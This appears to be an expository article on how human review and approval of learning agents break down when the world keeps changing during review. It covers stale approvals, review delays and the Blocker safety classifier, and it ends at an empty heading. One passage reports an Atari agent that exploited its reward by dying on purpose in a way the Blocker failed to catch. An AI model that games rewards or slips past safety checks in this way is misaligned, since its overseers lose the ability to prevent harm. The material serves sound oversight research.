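# Human review of learning agents when the world does not pause

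## The training loop and the assumption that the world waits

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. People often supply part of that score or can veto the agent's actions, because many goals are hard to write down as a formula. Most accounts of this arrangement assume, for simplicity, that nothing else happens while a person decides. This is usually true for a chess program but false for a robot in a busy street, and methods that work well in one case can fail badly in the other.

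### The loop

In an invented example, a controller cools a hall of computer servers. Once a minute it reads its sensors and picks a setting for the cooling plant. The *state* is everything about the hall that affects what happens next, such as the temperature and the load on the servers. The *action* is the setting. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, such as a small penalty for electricity and a large one for heat. The *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and training changes that rule to increase the total reward.

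The adding up needs some care, since the hall runs indefinitely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long technical overview of the field, gives the standard definition of the sum, which goes by the name of the return:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. The controller takes one-minute steps, so a penalty half an hour away still counts for about 0.74 of its full size. Setting γ = 0.99 is also equivalent to assuming a 1% chance at every step that the interaction ends there, so that it lasts about 100 steps on average.

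Many tasks have a natural end. An *episode* is one bounded run that trainers score as a unit, such as a game of chess, a robot's attempt to reach a goal, or a conversation with a chatbot. Tasks with no natural end are called *continuing* tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists data-centre cooling, traffic control and network management as examples.

Each step in this loop is one decision, however long it takes. The agent observes a state and acts, and the environment moves to the next state. The loop does not represent any delay between these events. This omission is harmless if the controller responds within the minute it has for each decision, but a human reviewer usually cannot respond that quickly.

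Reviewers can approve an action before the agent carries it out, score it afterwards, or answer a question during a run. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, distinguish instructive feedback, which tells an agent what to do (for example, a correction), from evaluative feedback, which tells it how well it is doing (for example, a judgement that one run was better than another). Much chatbot training relies on such comparisons, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pieces of recorded behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list many other forms of feedback, including rankings, numerical scores, advice about single actions and plain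 language.

Work on human feedback has included little discussion of timing, probably in part because a recording does not change while somebody watches it. But the situation can change while a person considers a request for approval.

### What a pause has to hold still

Suppose a review in the server hall takes 30 minutes. The hall is at 24 °C and its limit is 30 °C. If the controller holds its present setting while it waits for an answer, the hall warms by 0.2 °C a minute, or 6 °C in 30 minutes, so it reaches its limit just as the answer arrives. If the controller had requested the review at 25 °C, the answer would have come five minutes too late. A reviewer who approved an action for the hall at 24 °C has also given a stale approval, because the hall has since warmed to 30 °C.

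The pause assumption is the assumption that the environment, the agent or both stay unchanged while a review takes place. It bundles together three claims:

- The state does not change between the proposal of an action and its execution.
- The next episode starts from a reset world.
- Nobody updates the agent while a person judges its past behaviour.

Each can fail without the others. The people who train the agent decide whether to update it, but the rest depends mostly on the environment.

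| Setting | Does the state hold still during a review? | Does the next episode start from a reset world? |
|---|---|---|
| Board game without a clock | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator | Yes, if its operators stop it | Yes |
| Coding in a private copy of a project | Yes | Yes, given a fresh copy |
| Drafting a text for one patient reader | Mostly | Mostly |
| Shared code or a live database | No, colleagues keep changing it | No |
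| Conversation | Only while the other person waits | The transcript clears, but the person remembers |
| Robot among people | No | Only if someone puts everything back |
| Financial market | No | No, earlier trades stay on the books |
| Server hall | No | No |

### The state between proposal and execution

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write out two short program loops, one synchronous and one real-time. In the synchronous loop, the environment waits until the agent produces an action, however long that takes. In the real-time loop, the environment advances at a fixed interval, whether or not an action is ready. They note that the synchronous loop suits coding and most computer use, where little changes unless the agent acts, and that the real-time loop becomes equivalent to the synchronous one if the interval is long enough.

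Whether a world "waits" depends on how far its state moves in the time a reviewer takes to answer. A document that its owner edits twice a day waits well enough for a ten-minute review. The server hall warms by only 0.1 °C in thirty seconds, so it waits for a review of that length, but not for a thirty-minute one.

Tests of AI agents have mostly used environments that wait for the agent to act. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes this as a common assumption in existing evaluations and offers games that advance whether or not the agent has responded, with a default action whenever it is late. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) runs its tasks under different clocks. Under the paused clock, no time passes in the environment while the model thinks. Under the wall clock, the environment keeps changing, and the action takes effect at the time of the observation plus the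 model's actual delay. The same calculation applies to a request for approval, with a reviewer's 30 minutes in place of the model's few seconds.

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm can result from the delay while a model decides what to do. Eight AI models steered an agent through simulated city streets, once with the simulator frozen while the model decided and once with it running. In the hardest setting, the agents reached their destination about equally often, in 91.3% of frozen runs and 94.1% of live ones. But the share of runs that finished without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run. About 84% of the live collisions happened while the model was still deciding. Raising the models' reasoning effort slightly reduced collisions during execution, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but increased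 collisions during deliberation from 34.3 to 56.1.

The exact figures are open to doubt because the models received different instructions in the two modes, and real pedestrians would probably step around a hesitating robot more often than simulated ones do. The delay was also the model's own thinking time, with no human reviewer involved. Still, a better decision cannot prevent a collision that happens during the wait, and this applies to a careful human reviewer at least as much as to a careful model.

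Some of the trouble comes from training. Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model to play the arcade games Frogger and Snake in versions that paused until it acted. At the fastest pace they tested, it lost at least 97% of its reward. A model trained against a running clock lost 18% on its training tasks and 31% on new ones. Two arcade games are weak evidence about robots or server halls, but they suggest that an agent can learn to cope with a changing world if it trains in one.

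### The reset between episodes

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the textbook procedure for episodic tasks, which restores a standard starting state at the end of each episode. This is very convenient, because nothing the agent did in one episode can affect its score in the next, and a reviewer can judge each episode on its own.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explicitly makes the corresponding assumption about the learner in Arbital's *Problem*, a post on how to get safe and useful AI out of episodic reinforcement learning. He assumes that the learner maximises its performance in each episode independently and ignores interactions between episodes. He calls this assumption apparently optimistic but consistent with practice, and suggests that crude measures such as resetting the learner between episodes will often be enough to treat each episode separately.

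Resetting the learner, however, does not reset the world. Wiping the controller's memory at midnight leaves the hall as warm as it was. If the controller saved electricity on Monday by letting the temperature rise slowly, Tuesday's run starts in a warmer hall and scores worse because of it, but a reviewer who looks only at Monday sees a saving. Similarly, a chatbot's next conversation may start with an empty transcript, but the user still has the advice from the last one and may have acted on it.

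### The agent while someone judges it

Murphy distinguishes three concurrent processes: the state of the environment, the internal state the agent uses to track it, and the parameters of the policy, which a learning algorithm adjusts, possibly at a slower pace. A trainer can keep the parameters fixed during review by running the steps in turn. The agent produces a batch of episodes and stops, people judge them, the algorithm updates the policy, and the next batch begins. The parameters also stay fixed in a deployed agent whose developers never update it, however much the world around it changes.

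If training and review take turns, an expensive machine sits idle while people read. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore limit their survey to methods in which the agent does not have to wait for feedback and the person need not always be present, and they regard this as key to making the approach practical. The agent keeps practising on episodes that nobody has judged, guided by the reward model. When a judgement arrives, it may concern a version of the agent that training has already replaced. Policy staleness is the gap between the version that produced the action and the version now in training. It can be large even in chess, where the position does not change during a review.

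### Two delays

Review is *synchronous* if the agent waits for it before continuing, and *asynchronous* if the agent and its environment carry on in the meantime. Both kinds involve two delays. The *review delay* runs from a proposed or completed action until the reviewer's judgement arrives. The *correction delay* runs from an action until the judgement on it has changed the agent's behaviour. The correction delay is always at least as long as the review delay, because a judgement can't change behaviour before it arrives.

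In the server hall, the review delay is 30 minutes. If the judgement goes to an operator who can override the controller immediately, the correction delay is hardly longer. If the judgement waits for the next round of training, the correction delay lasts until the new version is in service, and the controller makes another decision every minute until then.

Review comments can pile up unused in practice. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week for three months. The lecturer wanted to know whether the comments were good before letting them shape what students saw, and so changed the assistant only once, in week 9, by revising its standing instructions to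 ask for shorter explanations and less revealing hints. Comments from the early weeks waited nearly two months, and comments made after week 9 had no effect on the assistant during the study. The lecturer's caution was reasonable, since a hasty correction can be worse than none, but it left all eight tutors still unsure at the final workshop what their work achieved.

### Gates and switches

How much a delay matters depends on what happens if the reviewer says nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by this kind of causal question. A human is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them from outside.

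Baum and Laux illustrate the break using an older scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves; at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it. The scale treats this as one more step, but they see a change of kind. If the reviewer is slow, a level 5 system keeps the old setting and the hall warms up, whereas a level 6 system applies the new setting, good or bad, once the time to veto runs out. Neither default is safe in general, and the harm from waiting for approval depends on what happens in the meantime.

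Within the corrective role, they distinguish three modes. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors operations in real time and can step in immediately. In the asynchronous mode, the person goes through logs or audits periodically, and any correction affects later behaviour. Faas and colleagues place their tutors in this mode. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system operates and revises them based on how it behaves.

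These labels differ from synchronous and asynchronous review as defined above, which depend on whether the agent waits. Baum and Laux classify review by whether someone can intervene before a decision takes effect. If an organisation holds back a week's decisions until someone has checked them, they call that "synchronous with latency". They also count review as synchronous when an operator watches a dashboard, ready to press a stop button, even though the agent never waits. Lindner and El-Assady call feedback synchronous if it is given in real time and asynchronous if it is given before or after the agent acts.

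A person can be a gate without providing oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision but no longer reads them is a necessary step in the process but does not check it. Baum and Laux therefore tie oversight, including the kind the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, to the corrective role. They require that the person be prepared and able to reduce the risk substantially, and leave the question of how much is enough to other work. In a live environment, where the state keeps changing whether or not the agent acts, speed has to be a large part of the answer.

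One person can have different roles in controlling different parts of the same machine. In the paper's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver acts as a gate. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so there the driver acts as a switch. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could object, so the driver can only adjust the braking sensitivity in advance. A 30-minute review makes the server hall more like the emergency braking than the lane change. A rule that turns the cooling to full above a set temperature would protect the hall during the wait, if that temperature is low enough for the cooling plant to catch up.

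## Environments that change while an agent decides

The textbook model behind most reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states S, actions A, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the state becomes s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore the past. The model does not include the time the agent spends choosing, so an action always takes effect in the state for which the agent chose it.

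Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "turn-based interaction" for a model in which the environment does not change while the agent chooses an action. Engineers have applied this model to moving machines by freezing a simulator during the choice or by making the choice so fast that the change is negligible. Neither method works for a 30-minute review of a real server hall, because the hall cannot be frozen and the review is too slow for the change to be negligible.

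### The action already on its way

Suppose the controller in the server hall needs its full minute to compute a setting. It reads 24 °C at noon and has its answer at 12:01. Until then, the cooling plant runs on the previous setting. Two halls that are both at 24 °C at noon can therefore have different temperatures a minute later if the previous setting was strong cooling in one and weak cooling in the other, so the current temperature alone is no longer enough to predict the next one.

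Ramstedt and Pal solve this by adding the missing item to the state. Their extended state is the pair x_t = (s_t, a_t), where a_t is the action that the agent chose one step ago and that takes effect now. During each step two things happen at once:

s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, a_t)

a_{t+1} ~ π(· | s_t, a_t)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and π is the policy. The environment keeps changing under the old action while the policy selects the next one. Ramstedt and Pal prove that this process behaves exactly like an ordinary turn-based one in which each state is a pair of the environment's state and the old action, so existing algorithms can run on it. It is also equivalent to a decision process in which every action arrives one step late. Turn-based problems can also be expressed in the real-time framework. Chess, for example, fits if an extra variable records whose turn it is.

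Leaving the pending action out of the state hurts learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) compares a standard learning algorithm with and without the extended state, which includes that action, under a constant one-step delay. The algorithm learned the task with the extended state but did little better than chance without it.

Even with the extended state, learning is harder than when the environment pauses. The action an agent chooses now becomes the pending action and affects the environment and the reward only one step later, so the learner needs two updates to learn what would take one with the pause. Ramstedt and Pal predicted that this would hurt Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, and it did worse in the real-time versions of their simulated tasks. They then built an algorithm that takes the one-step delay as known, and it learned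 much faster. On four of six tasks it also beat Soft Actor-Critic running with the pause, although its different network design probably accounts for some of that advantage.

### Longer delays

The same repair works for any fixed delay. If the agent learns the state d steps late, it has to remember the last state it observed and everything it has done since:

x_t = (s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1})

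*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits this result to Bertsekas (1987) for actions that arrive late and to Altman and Nain (1992) for observations that arrive late. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out that the two cases are equivalent when the delay is constant. The extended state contains all the information the agent can have at that moment, and the best policy for the extended process is also best for the delayed one.

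With |S| ordinary states, |A| actions and a delay of d steps, there are |S| × |A|^d extended states. If the agent has 10 actions and the delay is 3 steps, that is 10^3 = 1,000 times as many states. For a server-hall controller that chooses among 10 settings once a minute, a 30-minute delay would multiply the number of states by 10^30, and no learner could visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

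The problem is often easier than this worst case. A controller that holds one setting throughout the wait needs to store only that setting. If it has a good model of how the hall warms, it can also estimate the present temperature from the old reading and the list of actions, and act on that estimate. The estimate can't account for unexpected events, such as a fan failing ten minutes ago, because the controller's record of its own actions doesn't include them.

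A long queue of pending actions also delays an agent's response to danger. In the model defined in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), the environment executes the oldest pending action at the next step regardless of what the agent decides now, so a new decision takes effect only after the actions already sent.

### Steps that last different times

Semi-Markov decision processes relax another restriction, the rule that every step takes equally long. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving* (2020) gives the value of an action in such a process as

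Q(s, a) = Σ F(t | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a) + γ^t · Q(s′, π(s′))]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and durations t. F gives the probability that the next decision comes t time units after the agent chooses a, and γ^t discounts the future by the time that actually passes. This suits an action such as "drain and refill the cooling loop", which might take ten minutes or forty.

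But this formula counts time only from when the agent has chosen. For this reason, Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* that Markov and semi-Markov models, as usually applied, do not capture a world that changes while the agent is computing.

There is a way round the objection, which is to treat thinking as part of the action. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let the agent choose how many frames k to spend on a decision. For the first k − 1 frames, a fast "reflex" policy supplies the actions while a slower search runs in the background. In frame k the agent carries out the result of the search. From above, the whole package looks like one long action with a known duration:

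V(s_t) = E[r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}·r_{t+k−1} + γ^k·V(s_{t+k})]

V is the expected return from a state, and E averages over the choice of k and what happens next. The formula has no separate penalty for thinking, but an agent that thinks too long ends up in a worse state s_{t+k}. Adding pending actions to the state would be awkward here, because the delay varies and the agent keeps acting while it waits.

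### The robot arm and the egg

Travnik and colleagues showed on a real machine how much a small delay inside the agent can matter. They used SARSA, a classic learning algorithm in which the agent normally observes, chooses its next action, learns from the previous step, and only then acts. Their "reactive" version acts first and learns afterwards. If the environment doesn't change while the agent computes, the two versions have the same experiences and learn the same policy.

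In their first experiment, a robot arm moved at constant speed until a signal changed from "normal" to "emergency" at a random moment, and the agent had to learn to stop it. The researchers lengthened the learning update by up to half a second. The reactive agent's typical reaction time was about half the added delay, because the signal changed, on average, midway through an update. The standard agent took a full update longer, because it had to finish another update before it could send the stop command.

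In the second experiment, a person pressed a button to stop the arm as it moved down towards an egg, trying to halt it as close to the egg as possible without touching it. Four people took part, with 80 runs for each version of the agent and a 50-millisecond delay added to every condition. The standard agent failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reactive one, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop button.

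The study had four participants and used an artificial delay, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It does separate the review delay from the correction delay, which are easy to confuse. People made the same kind of judgement and pressed the same button in all conditions, so the review delay did not depend on the agent. The extra broken eggs came from the time between the press and the stop, which is part of the correction delay. Quick review is of limited use if the agent is busy with something else when the answer arrives.

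### Language models against a running clock

Modern agents built on language models take far longer than 50 milliseconds to decide. They often need more than ten seconds for one action, according to *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026). Most benchmarks still pause while the agent decides, as *System1-Arena* (2026) confirms, but enough now keep running that *The World Won't Wait* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the kind of clock they use.

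The most informative exceptions run the same tasks with and without counting the model's thinking time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. In one task, the agent writes to several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The simulated clock normally advances while the model generates text, but not in an "instant" mode. *Realtime-Bench*, whose clocks work the same way, has 50 web and game tasks, such as winning a live auction. Aggarwal and Welleck built 100 small games, including one in which the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving.

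| Test | Model | Success with thinking time counted | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froger and colleagues, time-sensitive tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.1% | 26.7% |
| Froger and colleagues, time-sensitive tasks | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| *Realtime-Bench* | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 14.0% | 70.0% |
| *Realtime-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 24.0% | 70.0% |
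| Aggarwal and Welleck | GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 9.0% | 75.0% |

The rows cannot be compared with one another because their tasks differ. Within each row, the task and the model stay the same, so the gap is the loss in performance caused by delay. The gap has persisted as models have improved, and it is largest for the most recent model in the table.

Most of that gap comes from the models' slowness. When Aggarwal and Welleck slowed their games by a factor of 64, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9% to 57%. Busy servers explain only part of the gap. *Realtime-Bench* also has a clock that advances by a fixed amount for each token, the small unit of text that a model produces, which removes the effect of hardware differences. On that clock, Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, still far below its 70% in a paused world.

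More reasoning did little to help agents in environments that kept changing, and sometimes made their results worse. GPT-5's success rate on Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks fell from 5.2% at minimal reasoning effort to 2.3% at low and 0.0% at high, while its success rate on tasks that only require a long series of correct actions rose from 31.9% to 69.2%. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to the highest setting added eight percentage points on versions of the games that do not require real-time action, but only one point on the live games. The collisions in *RT-Safe* fit this pattern, since extra deliberation left the simulated robot standing in traffic for longer.

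Allowing GPT-6 Astra to run code did help. In Aggarwal and Welleck's tests, its success on the live games rose from 9% to 31%. The model wrote scripts that monitored the screen and acted between its responses. In the keyboard game, a script found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. The model had, in effect, set rules in advance for a faster program to apply, like the temperature limit that turns the cooling to full.

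### Acting and thinking at the same time

Several designs build this division of labour into the agent. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* compares three of them in its collection of games, Real-Time Reasoning Gym. A reactive agent must answer within each step of the game. A planning agent reasons without a time limit and then carries out a series of moves. The third design, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One plans without interruption, while the other reads the latest state and the unfinished plan and picks a move before the step ends.

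Scores run from 0 to 1. As the games became harder, the reactive agent's average fell from 0.89 to 0.15, because it took nearby rewards and walked into traps. The planning agent scored 0.92 when each step lasted as long as it takes to generate 32,000 tokens, but only 0.05 at 4,000 tokens a step. In one game of Snake, it steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. AgileThinker fell only to 0.50 in the harder games and to 0.58 in the faster ones.

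The researchers repeated the test on a real clock with one game step every six minutes. The planning agent still scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 in the three games, against 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 for AgileThinker. An agent can fall behind even in an environment this slow if it takes longer than one step to answer and does not check for changes in the meantime.

AgileThinker always thinks in the background. Muppidi and colleagues instead trained a small extra network to decide when thinking is worth the wait. Their agents are game-playing programs that search ahead through possible moves, not language models. In Pac-Man, the network had the agent react at once when a ghost was close and allowed longer searches when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, the agent barely searched on an empty board and planned longer on a crowded one. Compared with the best fixed thinking time, scores rose from 2,149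 to 2,370 in Pac-Man and from 27.6 to 45.6 in Tetris. The gains largely held on real hardware, with the game on one processor and the search on another. The search used a perfect simulator of the game, so it could work out what state the game would be in when its answer arrived, which limits how widely the results apply.

A language model can also learn to manage its own thinking time. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model against a running clock, and it performed well in Frogger and Snake. They made three changes to the usual training procedure. They collected the training games from a live environment, gave the model new observations while it was still reasoning, and started with a slow clock that gradually sped up. At the fastest pace in Snake, the average reward on the training tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.55 with live games alone, to 0.60 with observations during reasoning, and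 to 0.85 with the gradual speed-up.

In a new Frogger task at the fastest pace, the agents lost for different reasons. The agent trained in a world that waited for it never made a bad move, but it lost every game because a car hit it while it was thinking. An agent forced to answer within each step was never late, but bad moves ended 76% of its games. The agent trained with all three changes won 69% of its games, and its losses came from both slow decisions and bad moves. An ordinary accuracy test would have ranked the first agent top, because such a test checks only whether each decision was right for the situation in which the agent began to think. The gradual speed-up, however, works only if the trainer can set the world's speed, which rules out most physical environments.

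### From a slow model to a slow reviewer

Much of this applies directly when a human reviewer causes the delay. An agent waiting for approval of a single action also has to keep track of what the reviewer saw and what has happened since. The agent's behaviour while it waits affects the outcome as much as the reviewer's decision does.

People are sometimes faster than agents. In the games of *Realtime-Bench*, 27 volunteers acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. The volunteers won 72.0% of their games, and the best agent won 31.7%. In the web tasks, which came with detailed instructions, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. The paper's explanation is that people may need longer to understand unfamiliar rules. Someone ready to press a stop button is in a position like that of the game players, while someone who has to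 read an agent's request, find the relevant facts and form an opinion is doing something closer to the web tasks. That reviewer may also be away when the request arrives.

Human delays are long and variable. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) treats constant and random delays as separate kinds of decision process, and the list of the last d actions fits only the constant kind. A reviewer might reply in two minutes, in two hours or never. An agent could treat every answer as if it took the maximum time, but that loses the benefit of quick answers, and there may be no maximum. Muppidi and colleagues' agent chooses its own delay, so its result arrives at a known time, whereas an agent that asks a person has only a probability for each waiting time, like the F of the semi-Markov model. That probability changes with the time of day and the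 number of other requests in the queue.

Faster hardware can't shorten a human delay either. Slowing a game by a factor of 64 gives a model the same advantage as making the model 64 times faster, and chips and models do get faster. The same factor would cut the server hall's 30-minute review to 28 seconds, but nobody can make a reviewer 64 times faster. Faster agents widen the mismatch. A controller that makes one decision a minute makes 30 before the reviewer responds to the first, and one upgraded to make ten a minute makes 300.

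Human review has two advantages over these cases. The reviewer's deliberation uses none of the agent's capacity, so the agent can keep observing and acting with its full ability. A model that is itself deliberating often has no capacity left to act, which is why so many of the agents above failed by standing still. The agent can also usually withdraw a request that is still waiting for an answer, whereas a queued action in a delayed decision process is carried out whatever happens. If the hall starts to warm faster than expected, the controller can cancel its old request and send a new one, provided that its designers gave it a way to do so.

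## Approval before action, and how it goes out of date

Approval before action is the strictest kind of review, because the agent does not act until a person agrees. Pausing the agent is easy to confuse with pausing the world, which means that nothing else changes while the agent waits. Almost any software agent can pause itself, but only a few environments, such as simulators and games, can pause with it. An early experiment on approving every action of a learning agent used games that could be paused.

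### Human Intervention RL

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether an agent could learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the agent learns that an action is bad by trying it. In their scheme, Human Intervention RL, a person saw the current state and the agent's proposed action at each step, before the action reached the environment. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent.

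Nobody can do this for the millions of steps that training takes, so the researchers also trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. The work had three phases:

1. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched a new agent play an Atari video game and blocked its catastrophic actions. The game ran slowly enough for the researcher to keep up.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker. They tuned it to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it sometimes blocked a safe action.
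3. The Blocker took over, and the game ran at its usual speed for 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers picked one outcome in each Atari game to count as a catastrophe, since nothing in these games is really catastrophic. They chose only outcomes that a player can avoid at the last moment. This ruled out losing a point in Pong, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier. An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

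| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. After the human phase, a second agent could carry out catastrophic actions but lost a large amount of reward each time. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent no longer experienced the penalty once it avoided the bottom of the screen, and it forgot what it had learned as training continued. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion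 and 0.3.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating Level 1 than by playing Level 2. The first Blocker worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker's training data presumably contained nothing like this, and it did not prevent these deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The rules of the game had not changed, but the agent's behaviour had moved away from the cases that the person had judged.

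The paper estimates the human time needed, C, with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ rises as the agent improves. After 200,000 frames it was about 100,000, and if it had been that high from the start, the labelling would have taken 110 days of human attention. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate is at least a year. Where the Blocker succeeded, it still saved a lot of work. In a shorter version of the paper with the same title, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) compare four hours of labelling in Space Invaders with an estimated 125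 hours to supervise the whole training run.

Phases 1 and 2 require control over the game's speed. A person who needs 0.8 seconds per observation can't check every action at normal speed, and somebody has to prevent harmful actions while the Blocker trains. Saunders and colleagues say the environment must be slow enough for a person to intervene, which rules out inherently fast tasks. A computer task can be slowed down, but learning may then be too slow to be useful.

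They also suggest a version in which the person need not be on call. An algorithm blocks any action that seems to lead somewhere new, and a person judges it later. This assumes that the agent can safely stay where it is in the meantime. An agent in a maze can wait outside an unexplored room, but a server hall keeps warming while the agent that cools it waits for a decision.

In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that even the safety driver of a self-driving car can struggle to notice a problem and intervene in time, and that other robotics tasks might be similar. He also doubted that people could hand over completely to a Blocker in many domains. If some situations arise only late in training, a person must either watch throughout or rely on a detector that calls them back when something new happens.

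### Frameworks that pause only the agent

Developers now build approval into language-model agents with standard software that makes waiting easy. According to LangChain's documentation, its agent-building toolkit, LangGraph, has a function that interrupts a run, saves its state and waits indefinitely for a person's input. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit, describes a similar pause in which the developer can store the run's state in a database, shut down the server and resume later. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* (updated in October 2026) describes an agent that can wait for hours or days without using computing power.

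These tools save the agent's place in its task, but they do not save or freeze the customer records, prices or stock levels that the task concerns. One of OpenAI's examples is a tool that cancels an order. If the order ships while the request waits, the resumed agent still has permission to cancel it. OpenAI's advice for long waits concerns new versions of the agent's own code, not changes in the outside world. LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long interruption instead of assuming that the earlier state is still valid, but the developer has to write that check.

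Pausing for approval can itself cause changes. When a LangGraph run resumes, it repeats the interrupted step from the beginning. If the agent had already created a record in that step, it may create a second one, so LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause.

### When an approval stays valid

A stale approval is an approval given for a state of the world that no longer holds when the agent acts on it. Read literally, this covers almost every approval, because something will have changed. Most changes are harmless. An approval stays valid if three conditions hold:

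- The facts that the reviewer relied on are still true.
- The action still has the same effect.
- No better option has appeared.

Fritz and McIlraith (2012), in *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, apply similar tests to plans rather than approvals. In one example, a football-playing robot plans to turn towards the goal and drive there with the ball. The plan works only while the ball is less than 10 cm away, so it fails if the ball rolls out of that range but not if it rolls closer. Their planner records which facts each candidate plan depends on, and when a fact changes, it rechecks only the plans that depend on it. It also keeps track of the alternatives, because a change can make another plan better even if the current one still works.

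A human reviewer rarely leaves such a record. A click on "approve" doesn't show which facts the reviewer relied on and which they ignored. The third condition also depends on what the reviewer was asked. A better alternative invalidates the approval if the reviewer chose the action as the best available, but not if they agreed only that it was acceptable.

Suppose the server hall is at 24 °C at noon, six degrees below its 30 °C limit, when the agent proposes a setting that would stop the warming but not cool the hall down. With that much margin, the reviewer reasonably approves it. But the review takes 30 minutes, and by the time the approval arrives, the hall has reached its limit. The setting would still stop the warming, so the second condition holds, but it would now keep the hall at 30 °C, and stronger cooling is clearly better.

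The result depends on what the controller does during the wait. Suppose that full cooling lowers the temperature by 0.2 °C a minute.

| Behaviour from 12:00 to 12:30 | Temperature at 12:30 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old setting | 30 °C | The hall reaches its limit before anyone acts |
| Apply the proposed setting without approval | 24 °C, if the proposal is sound | A bad proposal runs for 30 minutes unchecked |
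| Switch to full cooling | 18 °C | The hall wastes electricity and becomes colder than the reviewer expected |

Keeping the old setting is a choice to let the hall warm, and it can be the most dangerous option available. But if the controller acted without approval and the proposal were a mistake that doubled the rate of warming, the hall would reach 30 °C at 12:15, well before the reviewer answered.

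The third option is expensive if it lasts for the whole wait, but the controller could keep the old setting until the hall reached 27 °C and then switch to full cooling. This would use electricity to bring the hall back to 24 °C at 12:30, so the approval would fit the conditions again. Finding the best behaviour for a wait of unknown length is harder.

### How often approvals expire

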